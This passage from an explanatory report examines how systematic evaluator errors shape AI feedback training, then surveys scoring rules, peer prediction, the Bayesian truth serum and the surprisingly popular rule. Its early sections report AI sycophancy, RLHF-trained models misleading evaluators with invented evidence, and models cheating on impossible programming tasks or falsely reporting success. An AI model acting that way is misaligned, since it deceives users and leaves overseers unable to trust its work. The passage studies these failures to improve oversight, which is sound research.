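The premise about training is the most open to dispute, because it depends on whether evaluators' mistakes consistently raise the scores of particular answers. The objection that neural networks cope well with bad labels applies only to random errors. Networks can learn to recognise handwritten digits from data containing twenty random labels for every correct one, because the random labels are spread over ten digits, about two for each, so the correct digit is still the most common label, with about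 three. If most labellers mistake the same 7 for a 1, however, "1" is the most common label for it, and the network learns the mistake.

Studies of automatic checkers support this distinction. In controlled experiments reported in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), a checker consistently gave the wrong reward to answers with a certain property. Depending on the type of error, the model learned more slowly, stopped improving, or got much worse. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such research, finds that random errors mostly delay learning. It concludes that a checker's error rate matters less than whether the model can find and reproduce an error, though it warns that the evidence is thin outside a few settings. The evidence is also thin for human evaluators, since these studies tested automatic checkers.

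### Sycophancy

A sycophantic AI system agrees with what its user says or implies, even when the user is wrong. Evaluators may reward this because they share the user's mistake or because agreement seems more supportive. Shapira and colleagues used sycophancy to test when training amplifies an error.

Researchers took factual questions and either added a wrong suggestion from the user or had the user challenge the model's answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. Agreement received the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. For each of these questions, the researchers then had a model write several answers and kept the highest-scoring one. The more answers the model wrote, the more often the one they kept was sycophantic. On the remaining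 questions, where corrections scored higher, the same procedure made sycophancy less common.

Like adding voters in the jury theorem, harder training strengthens whichever kind of answer has the advantage, so it can improve a system on most questions while making it worse on the rest.

A few strong judgements can outweigh many weak ones when the reward model learns its scores. Suppose evaluators prefer the sycophantic answer 60% of the time in nine comparisons out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth. In the Bradley-Terry formula, the average difference in scores is

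$$\frac{9\ln(0.6/0.4) + \ln(0.01/0.99)}{10} \approx -0.09$$

so sycophantic answers score slightly lower on average. If evaluators reliably notice the most blatant errors, this can keep the average score in favour of accuracy. It gives less protection when training pushes hard, because the highest-scoring answers then matter more than the average.

Shapira and colleagues also work out the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop training from increasing sycophancy. To apply it, a developer must be able to detect agreement reliably and know which of the users' claims are false. The penalty can therefore correct a known bias, but not an error that nobody has noticed.

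In April 2025 OpenAI released a sycophantic model to the public by mistake. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI thinks this and the update's other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

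Before the release, OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released the update anyway because the users had responded well. It began withdrawing the update three days later and said that launching it had been the wrong decision.

Several things changed at once, so the case doesn't show how much the thumbs-up data contributed. But it does show that a test can miss a problem when it has the same weakness as the training. OpenAI made users' approval part of the reward, then relied partly on that approval in deciding that the model was ready. It discovered the problem quickly, but excessive flattery is relatively easy to see. A subtle error in a medical answer might please users just as much and go unnoticed.

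### An experiment on misleading answers, and its flaws

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiment on whether feedback training makes wrong answers more convincing, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained two small language models, one to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and the other to write programs. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one built for the task and one trained on general human preferences. For the programming task, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

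They then hired 35 people to judge the reading answers, giving them three minutes per answer, and ten students to judge the programs, giving them ten minutes per program. Training barely improved correctness, but evaluators approved more answers, including many more wrong ones.

| Task | Increase in approval | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
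| Reading, reward model for the task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The wrong answers were also different after training. Before training, the reading model sometimes argued for one answer but ended up supporting the other, and evaluators noticed. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. Wrong programs became harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests, and some of the wrong programs passed all of them.

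Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later examined the code and found serious problems with the reading task. During training, the software cut off each passage so early that 86 to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the passage. The language model could rarely work out the right answer, and the reward models could not identify it, so training could improve little except the persuasiveness of the model's arguments.

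Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the general reward model with a newer language model and gave both models the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance. They did not repeat the study's human evaluation, so they did not measure how convincing the remaining wrong answers were.

*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from the original researchers. They say that many developers cut off long texts to save computing power, and that they themselves withheld the passages from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to read them. Evaluators do often lack information, but the AI system in this experiment lacked it too, whereas in the problem that AISI describes, the system knows more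 than its evaluators.

The reading results are therefore weak evidence about ordinary feedback training. They show what can happen when right answers are unattainable and approval does not depend on the truth, much as in the bottom rows of the earlier table. The programming results are more reliable, though they come from ten students and one small model. The software also cut off about a third of the programming problems, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

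### The errors that survive review

Training on evaluators' feedback can increase the share of errors that are hidden from them, even if it never makes hidden errors more frequent. Suppose a system makes 100 errors, of which evaluators can see 80. Training removes 72 of the visible errors and none of the hidden ones, leaving 8 visible and 20 hidden. The system is much better, with 28 errors instead of 100, but a reviewer who notices every visible error now finds only 29% of all errors, down from 80%.

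Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* about using AI agents to research whether future AI systems are safe. Some of this work has no clear standard of success, and human judgement of it is systematically flawed. When developers train agents to produce research that people approve of, the remaining mistakes are concentrated where reviewers are least likely to catch them. Human researchers also want approval, but Bowkis and colleagues think AI-generated research is optimised for it more.

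AI agents may also make mistakes that reviewers do not expect. An agent testing whether a model secretly pursues its own goals might name the file "scheming_test.py", revealing the test's purpose to the model. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer might not think to check for it. If ten AI-written papers all rest on the same unnoticed assumption, their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent studies.

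In most fields, later experiments expose such mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues worry that this may not happen in time in AI safety research, because a mistaken conclusion that a system is safe could lead people to deploy it before anyone finds the error.

Bowkis and colleagues present an argument rather than measurements, and they acknowledge that many errors by current AI systems are still fairly easy to catch. They cite the developers' own tests with impossible programming tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time. To find out which errors escape review, they propose that one team have an AI agent hide errors in a set of research papers while another team looks for them with AI assistance. Because the researchers would know where all the errors were, they could record which kinds the reviewers missed.

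## Honest reports and correct reports: what payment without an answer key can achieve

An error can survive review because no reviewer is able to see it, because a reviewer did not look carefully, or because a reviewer saw something odd and kept quiet. Payment can help with the last two, even without an answer key. The payment schemes designed for this build on a simpler case, in which the truth eventually becomes known.

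### Payment when the truth comes out

Suppose an evaluator thinks a program is flawed with probability 63%, and a security audit will later settle the question. If the developer pays in proportion to the probability that the evaluator gave to the actual outcome, the evaluator gains by exaggerating. On average, reporting 63% earns $0.63^2 + 0.37^2$, or about 0.53, while reporting 100% earns 0.63.

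A proper scoring rule is a payment formula under which stating one's real probability maximises expected pay once the outcome is known. The logarithmic rule, for example, pays the natural logarithm of the probability that the evaluator gave to the actual outcome. If the evaluator's real probability is $p$ and the reported one is $q$, the expected score is

$$p \ln q + (1-p)\ln(1-q)$$

The slope of this expression, $p/q - (1-p)/(1-q)$, is zero only when $q = p$. The evaluator in the example expects a score of −0.66 from an honest report, −0.69 from reporting 50% and −0.92 from reporting 90%. The scores are negative, but the developer can add the same amount to all of them, and multiply them all by any positive number, without changing which report is best.

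The logarithmic rule sets no limit on the penalty for giving a near-zero probability to an outcome that then happens. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) discusses two alternatives that do limit it. One of them, the quadratic rule, pays twice the probability given to the actual outcome, minus the sum of the squares of all the reported probabilities.

All these rules need an outcome that the payer can observe in time and that the evaluator cannot influence. Miller and colleagues mention an admissions committee member who can veto a candidate, so that a negative rating from that member always matches the result. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, adds the case of an adviser who must estimate a firm's risk of bankruptcy. If the firm goes bankrupt, nobody will be left to pay the adviser, who therefore does best to report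 a risk of zero.

### Paying people to agree

When there is no outcome to check answers against, the developer can compare evaluators with one another. The simplest scheme pays two people if their answers match. The ESP game, an online game from 2004, showed two players the same picture and gave them points when both typed the same word. Waggoner and Chen (2013), in *Information Elicitation Sans Verification*, write that the game collected labels for more than a hundred million images. They call schemes of this kind "output agreement".

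Output agreement works well for a picture of a dog. But Lehmann describes a player who recognises an Iberian lynx in a picture and expects that the other player won't. The first player does better to type "lynx".

The same thing can happen to the uneasy evaluators in the earlier example, where 10% of programs are flawed and evaluators feel uneasy about 80% of flawed programs and 20% of sound ones. An uneasy evaluator thinks the program is flawed with probability 31%, so the chance that a second evaluator is also uneasy is

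$$0.31 \times 0.8 + 0.69 \times 0.2 \approx 0.38$$

If the other evaluator is honest, an uneasy evaluator therefore has a 38% chance of a match by admitting to unease and a 62% chance by denying it. Everyone has the same reason to report feeling fine, so the developer learns nothing.

Waggoner and Chen prove that output agreement elicits the best answer according to common knowledge, which is what all the participants know, know that the others know, and so on. It therefore suits questions that most people can answer, but it is a poor way to learn what only one reviewer knows, such as how an unfamiliar library behaves. They also prove that no scheme can give people a strict incentive to report truthfully whatever kind of private information they have, unless the designer knows something about that information or restricts what kind it can be.

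### Peer prediction

Peer prediction pays a report by how well it predicts other people's reports. Miller and colleagues designed the original version for settings such as product ratings and academic reviewing. In its simplest form, it has three steps:

1. Each evaluator reports an impression, "flawed" or "sound".
2. For each evaluator, the developer picks another evaluator as the peer, and uses the first one's report to calculate how likely the peer is to give each answer.
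3. The developer scores those probabilities against the peer's actual report, using a proper scoring rule.

Suppose that half of all programs are flawed and that each evaluator's impression is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. Two evaluators share an impression if both are right or both are wrong, which has a probability of $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$. An evaluator whose impression is "flawed" therefore expects the peer to report "flawed" with probability 68%. Under the logarithmic rule, the expected scores are

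$$\text{honest: } 0.68 \ln 0.68 + 0.32 \ln 0.32 \approx -0.63$$

$$\text{false: } 0.68 \ln 0.32 + 0.32 \ln 0.68 \approx -0.90$$

A false report makes the developer score the evaluator on the wrong probabilities. The scheme is incentive compatible, which means that each person does best by reporting honestly when the others do, so honest reporting by everyone is an equilibrium.

Peer prediction also removes the uneasy evaluators' reason to keep quiet. When 10% of programs are flawed, the developer estimates a 38% chance that the peer is uneasy if the evaluator reports unease, and a 22% chance if the evaluator reports feeling fine. An uneasy evaluator believes the 38% figure, and so expects a score of −0.67 for admitting unease and −0.74 for hiding it. The evaluator still expects to disagree with the peer, but loses nothing by admitting unease, because the developer's estimate already accounts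 for the likely disagreement.

Evaluators don't have to do these calculations, as long as they trust the developer to do them correctly. The developer can also scale the payments to make careful reading worthwhile. In the example with 80% accuracy, if the developer pays $10 plus $8 times the score, someone who reads the program and reports honestly expects $4.99, whereas someone who guesses without reading expects $3.90. The difference covers up to $1.09 worth of effort. Miller and colleagues point out that larger payments can outweigh a conflict of interest in the same way.

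The scheme makes the strong assumptions that the developer knows how often programs are flawed and how evaluators' impressions relate to the flaws, and that evaluators accept those figures. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating the figures from past ratings. If some evaluators have different priors, the developer can ask for those too, preferably before the evaluators see the product, because afterwards they may unconsciously adjust their priors.

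### Paying honest people for a wrong answer

In the worked case, the developer used the rate at which two evaluators agree, 68%. People whose impressions are wrong 80% of the time agree just as often as people whose impressions are right 80% of the time, since $0.2^2 + 0.8^2 = 0.68$ in both cases. Their expected scores are still −0.63 for an honest report of their impression and −0.90 for a false one. A developer can estimate the 68% from past reports without learning which were correct.

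Evaluators may be right about most programs but wrong about a particular kind, such as those with a flaw in a library that few of them have used. If 80% of evaluators think such a program is sound, they all still have reason to report honestly, because each expects the usual 68% chance of agreement. With the payments above, those who wrongly report "sound" get $5.71 on average, and the 20% who correctly report "flawed" get $2.09. The average over all evaluators is $4.99, the same as if 80% had been right.

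The payments worked as designed, since everyone read the program and truthfully reported an impression. But most of these honest reports are wrong, and the evaluators who gave them are paid more than those who reported correctly. If evaluators see their payments after each program, those who know the library may conclude that they are bad at the job.

Some evaluators may also stop being honest. An evaluator who recognises the flaw and knows that most others will miss it expects $2.09 for reporting "flawed" and $5.71 for reporting "sound", and so expects to lose $3.62 by being honest. Miller and colleagues acknowledge this problem and compare it to Canice Prendergast's model of "yes men", employees who have their own opinion of a plan but also some idea of what the boss will think, and who adjust their advice towards the boss's view.

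They suggest asking for the additional information separately. For instance, a panel of economists and computer scientists could rate each proposal's quality from the standpoint of both disciplines, so that an economist who can guess what the computer scientists will think can report that guess.

### The Bayesian truth serum

In 2004 Drazen Prelec proposed the Bayesian truth serum, a scheme in which each person gives an answer and a meta-prediction, which is an estimate of how other people will answer. The payer doesn't need to know anyone's prior, because the scheme uses the meta-predictions instead.

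Let $\bar{x}_k$ be the share of people who choose answer $k$, and let $\bar{y}_k$ be the geometric mean of the shares that people predicted for it. A person who chooses answer $a$ and predicts the shares $y_1, y_2, \dots$ receives

$$\ln\frac{\bar{x}_a}{\bar{y}_a} \;+\; \alpha \sum_k \bar{x}_k \ln\frac{y_k}{\bar{x}_k}$$

The first term, the information score, is positive if the person's answer is more common than people predicted. The second term, the prediction score, is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other. The positive number $\alpha$ sets the weight of the prediction score.

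In the earlier case, 10% of programs are flawed, and a very large crowd of evaluators report whether they feel uneasy. Uneasy evaluators predict that 38% of the crowd will be uneasy, and the others predict 22%. If everyone is honest, the results are as follows.

| | Flawed program | Sound program |
|---|---|---|
| Actual share of uneasy evaluators | 80% | 20% |
| Predicted share (geometric mean) | 34% | 24% |
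| Information score for "uneasy" | 0.85 | −0.19 |
| Information score for "not uneasy" | −1.17 | 0.07 |

An uneasy evaluator thinks there is a 31% chance that the program is flawed, and so expects 0.13 for saying they are uneasy and −0.31 for denying it. An evaluator who feels fine expects 0.04 for saying so and −0.17 for claiming to be uneasy. Both expect more from an honest report, even though uneasy evaluators expect to be in the minority.

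This is because people treat their own impression as evidence about everyone else's. Before reading the program, every evaluator expects 26% of the crowd to be uneasy. Feeling uneasy raises an evaluator's estimate to 38%. An uneasy evaluator should therefore expect unease to be more common than the crowd predicts on average, because that average includes people who feel fine and have lowered their estimates.

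The prediction score gives people a reason to answer the second question carefully. For a flawed program, uneasy evaluators who predict 38% score −0.36 and those who predict 22% score −0.77, before multiplying by $\alpha$.

The proof that honesty is an equilibrium assumes a crowd so large that no single person affects the averages. It also assumes that people share a prior, that their impressions are independent once the true state is fixed, and that people with the same impression draw the same conclusions from it. Later researchers designed versions that work with three people, at first only for questions with two answers. The assumption of a shared prior is harder to remove. Lehmann notes that data from the truth serum could be used to check whether priors are shared, but that no study reported doing so, and that people's priors often differ a great deal in published datasets.

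Like peer prediction, the truth serum can reward a shared mistake. Suppose half of all programs are flawed, everyone expects 68% of the others to share their impression, and 80% of the crowd is wrong about a particular program. The information score is then 0.31 for the wrong answer and −0.62 for the right one. On other questions, a correct minority answer may be more common than people predicted, and Prelec later used this gap between actual and predicted popularity to choose between answers as well as to pay for them.

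### Agreeing to report nothing

Honesty is only one equilibrium of these schemes. In the example with dollar payments, all the evaluators could report "flawed" every time without reading anything. Each would receive $6.91, almost $2 more than honest evaluators get, and would save the effort. No one could gain by being the only honest evaluator, because the peer's report no longer depends on the program.

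Under the truth serum, people could all give the same answer and predict that everyone else will too, and they would all score zero. When $\alpha = 1$, honest participants also average zero, so this is no worse than honesty. Waggoner and Chen prove that almost every scheme of this general kind has equilibria in which the payer learns nothing.

One response is to ask each evaluator about many similar programs, and to pay only for more agreement than chance would produce. Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed this in 2013 for questions with two possible answers, and Shnayder and colleagues extended it in 2016 to questions with more. In the form given by Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, an evaluator's reward for a program is

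$$\mathbb{1}[\text{the two reports match}] - \sum_s F_1(s)\,F_2(s)$$

The first part is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. $F_1(s)$ is how often the evaluator gives answer $s$ on programs that the peer did not review, and $F_2(s)$ is how often the peer gives it on programs that the evaluator did not review. The sum is therefore the rate at which the two would match by chance.

If half of all programs are flawed and impressions are right 80% of the time, honest evaluators match 68% of the time on the same program and 50% of the time on unrelated programs, so their average reward is 0.18. Evaluators who always report "flawed" match every time in both cases, so their average reward is zero. The rule also works for the uneasy evaluators. If they report unease, they have a 38% chance of a match, compared with 26% on an unrelated program, so they gain 0.12 on average. If they report no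 unease, they have a 62% chance, compared with 74%, so they lose 0.12 on average.

In *Truth Serums for Massively Crowdsourced Evaluation Tasks*, Kamble, Marn and colleagues (2016) also pay for matching answers, but they divide the payment by a measure of how popular the answer is across many questions, so matching on a rare answer pays more. In an experiment on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, their scheme was better than an earlier one at getting people to answer truthfully ($p = 0.02$). The researchers attribute this partly to the scheme's simplicity.

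Schemes with many questions can make honesty pay better than any empty agreement, but the payments still depend on patterns in the reports. If all evaluators reported "sound" when they thought "flawed", and vice versa, they would be paid as much as honest ones. Lehmann points out that even schemes designed to resist collusion cannot detect this. Evaluators are unlikely to reverse their reports together on purpose, but honest evaluators whose impressions are usually the reverse of the truth produce the same pattern, and the developer cannot detect them from the reports either.

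### Agreeing on something easy to see

Gao and colleagues raise a more practical objection. The proofs that honest reports earn the most assume that evaluators can coordinate only through the impressions the payer wants reported. But a student grading another student's essay can also see at a glance how long and how neat it is. If all the graders base their marks on length, they will agree very often, and because their marks will still vary from essay to essay, a deduction for chance agreement will not cancel their reward.

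Evaluators might report "flawed" whenever a program is longer than 200 lines. If half of the programs are that long, the evaluators' reports always match on the same program and would match half the time by chance, so their reward is 0.5, compared with 0.18 for careful and honest reading. Their reports are useless to the developer if length is unrelated to flaws. People who compare AI answers for a developer could just as easily report that the longer answer is better, since they already tend to favour longer answers.

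Gao and colleagues prove that no scheme can rule this out if it uses only the evaluators' reports and works without knowledge of how their impressions are distributed. For any two kinds of impression that a scheme can elicit honestly, one of them, A, must pay at least as well as the other, B. Suppose people get A from a glance and B from careful reading, and the payer wants B. Reading takes effort and pays no more, so everyone is better off if they all report A. The payer sees only the reports and cannot tell which kind of impression they describe.

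Their remedy is to check some reports against those of trusted evaluators, such as teaching assistants who mark a few of the essays themselves. The developer pays for agreement with the trusted report on those items, and a flat fee for the rest. What other evaluators do then has no effect on anyone's pay, so a high enough rate of checking makes careful, honest work the best choice even if everybody else is lazy. If $c$ is the cost of the effort, and a checked report earns $y_h$ on average after careful reading and $y_l$ after a glance, the rate must be at least

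$$p = \frac{c}{y_h - y_l}$$

Gao and colleagues prove that, for every peer-agreement scheme they knew of, paying for agreement with peers on unchecked items works worse than paying a flat fee for them. In the example, suppose the developer pays $10 times the reward for agreement beyond chance, and the effort of careful reading is worth 30 cents to an evaluator. If trusted evaluators are always right, a checked report earns $3 after careful reading and nothing if it is based on length. With a flat fee for unchecked reports, the developer must check 10% of reports to make careful reading worth the effort. With peer agreement, unchecked reports earn $1.80 after careful reading and $5 when everyone goes by length, so the developer must check more than 56% before honest evaluators are better off than evaluators who all go by length.

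The comparison counts only checks. Gao and colleagues assume that the payer does not mind how much the rewards cost, which is reasonable for course marks but less so for wages. They had already used checks with flat rewards for peer grading in a large class over three years, and report that the system worked well.

For overseeing AI, the difficulty is finding someone to do the checking. Gao and colleagues assume that trusted reports may be noisy but are not biased. In the problem AISI describes, no available judge is more expert than the AI model. If a senior reviewer overlooks the same flaw as everyone else, the checks reward evaluators for overlooking it too. A developer can use deliberately planted errors or wait to see how a few pieces of advice turn out, but planted errors cover only the kinds that somebody has already thought of.

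### How people respond

Lehmann reviewed more than 25 schemes for paying people without an answer key and found the evidence that these schemes make reports more accurate "sparse and generally weak". In most trials of the truth serum, researchers told participants that honest answers would earn the most, without explaining how the scheme worked. Lehmann calls this the intimidation method, because it works just as well whether or not a payment formula supports the claim.

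Telling people that a scoring method rewards honesty often does make their answers more honest. In experiments that Weaver and Prelec reported in 2013, people said which names and terms they recognised from a list that included invented ones. They claimed to know more of the invented items when they received a bonus for each item they said they knew. When the researchers also told them that the truth serum would reward honesty, the effect of the bonus almost disappeared. In another of the experiments, people who gave away real money donated 44% of their earnings. Those who answered hypothetically said they would donate 77%, but only 47% if they were told that honesty would be rewarded.

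In a 2010 study by Barrage and Lee, 40% of students voted for a donation when it was real and 81% when it was hypothetical. Telling students they would be scored with the truth serum reduced the hypothetical figure to 66%, but warning them that people tend to exaggerate their generosity worked just as well.

In *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*, Frank, Cebrian and colleagues (2017) tested honesty in surveys where they knew how honest answers should be distributed. According to Lehmann, they asked people to flip coins and roll dice, and paid extra for reports of heads and high numbers. Participants exaggerated less if they had read that honesty would pay, and seeing their scores after each report made little further difference. It is hard to credit this result to the truth serum's formula. The formula gives people no reason to report tails unless their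 own flip is evidence about other people's flips, which it isn't.

Another of Weaver and Prelec's experiments provides better evidence for the formula. Participants saw their scores but were not told that honesty paid. They claimed to recognize fewer invented items as the survey went on, as if they were learning from the scores. Lehmann considers this weak evidence.

People who can see how their payments work sometimes learn to exploit them. In 2014 Xi Alice Gao and three colleagues had people on Mechanical Turk play a very simple peer-prediction game many times. Each player received one of two signals, reported one, and could see what every combination of reports would pay. The players soon began to coordinate on false reports that paid more than honesty, while a comparison group paid a fixed sum was more truthful. As Lehmann notes, this was a severe test. Repetition made coordination easy,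 and honest reporting took no effort, so players paid a fixed sum had no work to shirk.

Explaining the payments can do harm even when people have nobody to coordinate with. *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2022) tested a proper scoring rule that pays in chances of winning $8, which is meant to keep honesty optimal for people who dislike risk. The researchers told undergraduates the probability that a computer had selected a red urn rather than a blue one, then asked them to report that probability. All of them read that an accurate report would give the best chance of winning.

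A student who knows that the probability of red is 80% has an 84% chance of winning if they report 80%. Reporting 70% lowers this by only one percentage point, and is attractive because it raises the chance of winning if the urn is blue from 36% to 51%, while lowering the chance if it is red from 96% to 91%.

| What students saw | False reports, all probabilities | False reports, probabilities other than 50% |
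|---|---|---|
| Full details of the payments | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| Full details and a calculator for the overall chance of winning | 32.5% | 39.8% |
| No figures for the payments | 21.7% | 20.3% |

With full details, false reports tended to shift towards 50%, and the calculator removed this tendency but not the false reports. In another version, students learned about the payments only through feedback after each round. The rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.1% in the last two. Danz and colleagues conclude that a rule should be incentive compatible in people's behaviour as well as in theory.

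*Lossed in translation* reports an experiment with 183 students in Amsterdam. It attributes some distorted reports to people's dislike of losses, and finds that an adjusted quadratic rule recovers their beliefs better. Such an adjustment may help where people misjudge their incentives in a predictable way.

A developer could promise evaluators that honesty pays and leave out the details, as the results of Danz and colleagues might suggest. With a proper scoring rule and an observable outcome, the promise is true for anyone who wants the best chance of winning. With peer prediction or the truth serum, it is true only if the other participants are honest and the scheme's assumptions hold, which the developer can't guarantee. Lehmann warns that the promise may be deceptive, and that people who discover this may stop trusting researchers' instructions.

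Two experiments give more encouraging evidence about effort. Karger and colleagues (2021) gave 1,284 people ten forecasting tasks and paid them in one of three ways: a flat fee, a proper score against the actual outcome, or a score for predicting the answers of a group of expert forecasters. Both kinds of score produced more accurate forecasts than the flat fee, with no significant difference between the two. People paid to predict the experts spent as much time and consulted as many sources as those scored against the outcome. But the experts were paid for being right, so they were closer to the trusted evaluators in a spot check than to ordinary peers.

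Baillon, Peker and van der Zee (2022) tested a scheme in which people bet on how many others would give a certain answer, and explained the payments in full. Participants guessed which of two boxes of coloured marbles was the real one. They could do an extra task to draw a marble from the real box as evidence. Those who bet on other people's answers did the extra task more often than those paid a flat fee, though less often than those who bet directly on the right box, and people who did more of it guessed better. The extra effort helped because the marbles came from the right box. If they had come from the other box without anyone knowing, the same effort would have made people surer of the wrong answer, and the bets on one another's answers would have paid just as well.

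## Surprisingly popular answers: overturning a mistaken majority

Evaluators paid for honest reports can still give different answers, and the developer must then choose between them. A majority vote fails on questions that most people get wrong. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes a rule that sometimes selects a minority answer. Each person gives an answer and a meta-prediction, as in the truth serum. The surprisingly popular rule then selects the answer whose actual share of the votes exceeds its predicted share.

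### The Philadelphia question

Prelec and colleagues illustrate the rule by asking whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, probably because they know it as a large, historic Pennsylvania city. The capital is Harrisburg, and people who know this tend to know that many others don't.

In one experiment, people who answered yes expected almost everyone to agree with them, while people who answered no expected to be in the minority. Both groups therefore predicted a large yes vote, but fewer people voted yes than they predicted. The two groups were about equally confident, so weighting the votes by confidence would not have changed the result. Prelec told Scientific American's *Hive Mind* that experts usually know what non-experts will think, which is why their predictions can reveal a mistake that the vote alone does not show.

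To apply the rule, the developer averages everyone's predictions of the yes vote. A person who answers no and expects 10% of others to agree has predicted a yes vote of 90%. When people judged whether Seattle is the capital of Washington State, 68% said yes, but the average prediction was 89%. The no vote was 32%, higher than the predicted 11%, so the rule selects no, which is correct because the capital is Olympia.

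### A model of the question

Prelec and colleagues explain the result with a simple model. If Philadelphia is the capital, 20/21 of people will vote yes, and if it is not, 2/3 will. Everyone knows these two figures but not which one applies. Everyone also starts with the same prior, a probability of 7/12 that Philadelphia is the capital. Each person then gets a private signal, which points to yes or no, and votes accordingly. By Bayes' rule, a person who votes yes believes that Philadelphia is the capital with probability

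$$\frac{\frac{7}{12}\times\frac{20}{21}}{\frac{7}{12}\times\frac{20}{21}+\frac{5}{12}\times\frac{2}{3}} = \frac{2}{3}$$

The same calculation makes a no-voter 5/6 sure that it is not the capital. To predict the yes vote, each person averages the two possible figures, weighted by how likely they think each one is:

$$\text{yes-voters: } \tfrac{2}{3}\times\tfrac{20}{21}+\tfrac{1}{3}\times\tfrac{2}{3}=\tfrac{6}{7} \qquad \text{no-voters: } \tfrac{1}{6}\times\tfrac{20}{21}+\tfrac{5}{6}\times\tfrac{2}{3}=\tfrac{5}{7}$$

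Philadelphia is not the capital of Pennsylvania, and in that case 2/3 of a large crowd, or 67%, votes yes. On average, people predict that 17/21 of the crowd, or 81%, will vote yes. The actual yes vote is lower than predicted, so the rule selects no.

Under this rule, yes needs more than 5/6 of the votes (about 83%) to win, instead of more than 50%. If a share $x$ of the crowd votes yes, the average prediction is $5/7 + x/7$, and $x$ exceeds this only when it is greater than 5/6. People would also have expected a yes vote of 5/6 before getting their private signals, since $\frac{7}{12}\times\frac{20}{21}+\frac{5}{12}\times\frac{2}{3}=\frac{5}{6}$. When nearly everyone would be inclined to vote yes whatever the truth, a yes vote of 67% is evidence for no.

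The guarantee behind the rule assumes a very large crowd, but a small one is often enough. With 30 people in this model, the rule selects the right answer about 96% of the time, compared with about 2% for a majority vote.

### The same votes with the opposite truth

Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, and most people know it. Prelec and colleagues chose the numbers in their model of this question to give exactly the same votes and confidence levels as the Philadelphia model.

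| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability of yes | 7/12 | 1/3 |
| Yes vote if yes is true | 20/21 | 2/3 |
| Yes vote if no is true | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| **True answer** | **No** | **Yes** |
| Actual yes vote | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Confidence of yes-voters | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Confidence of no-voters | 5/6 | 5/6 |
| Yes vote predicted by yes-voters | 6/7 | 1/2 |
| Yes vote predicted by no-voters | 5/7 | 1/4 |
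| Average prediction | 17/21 (81%) | 5/12 (42%) |

A developer who collects only votes and confidence ratings gets identical data for both questions. Any fixed method of combining these data therefore gives the same answer to both, and is wrong on one. A majority vote and a confidence-weighted vote both choose yes, which is wrong for Philadelphia, while picking the side with the higher average confidence gives no, which is wrong for Columbia. Only the meta-predictions differ between the questions. For Columbia, the yes vote of 67% is well above the predicted 42%, so the rule correctly selects yes.

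These two questions illustrate a general theorem about votes and confidence levels from ideal reasoners, none of whom is completely certain. For any set of these votes and confidence levels, and for each possible answer, Prelec and colleagues construct a model in which that answer is true and the reasoners would respond in exactly the same way.

To do this, they suppose that one answer is true. They divide the share of people who got each signal by the probability those people give to that answer, then rescale the results to add up to one. This gives the share of people expected to get each signal before anyone knew the truth. If no is true, the yes-voters contribute $\frac{2}{3}\div\frac{1}{3}=2$ and the no-voters $\frac{1}{3}\div\frac{5}{6}=\frac{2}{5}$, so the expected yes vote is 5/6, which gives the Philadelphia model. If yes is true, the contributions are 1 and 2, so the expected yes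 vote is 1/3, which gives the Columbia model.

Confidence ratings can still be useful, because the theorem applies only to a single question considered by itself. A developer might know from earlier questions that confident people are usually right about a certain subject.

### Why the correct answer exceeds its prediction

The proof that the rule works is short for a question with two possible answers. Let $t$ be the share of people who vote for the correct answer, and let $u$ be the share who would have voted for it if it had been wrong.

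The proof begins by showing that $t$ is greater than $u$. People vote for an answer when their evidence makes it likely enough, so those who vote for it give it a higher probability than those who vote against it. The prior lies between these two probabilities because it is their average, weighted by how likely each vote is before anyone gets a signal. A vote for an answer is therefore evidence for it, which by Bayes' rule means that such votes are more common when the answer is true than when it is false.

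Now consider someone who gives the correct answer a probability of $c$. This person predicts that its share of the votes will be

$$c\,t + (1-c)\,u$$

which is less than $t$ unless $c$ is 1. No one overestimates the vote for the correct answer, and anyone with any doubt underestimates it. The average prediction is therefore too low, and the correct answer is more popular than predicted.

Like the truth serum, the argument assumes a very large crowd, a shared prior, and private signals that are independent once the true state is fixed. It also assumes that people report honestly, that they know how the vote would go if each answer were true, and that an answer is more popular when it is true than when it is false.

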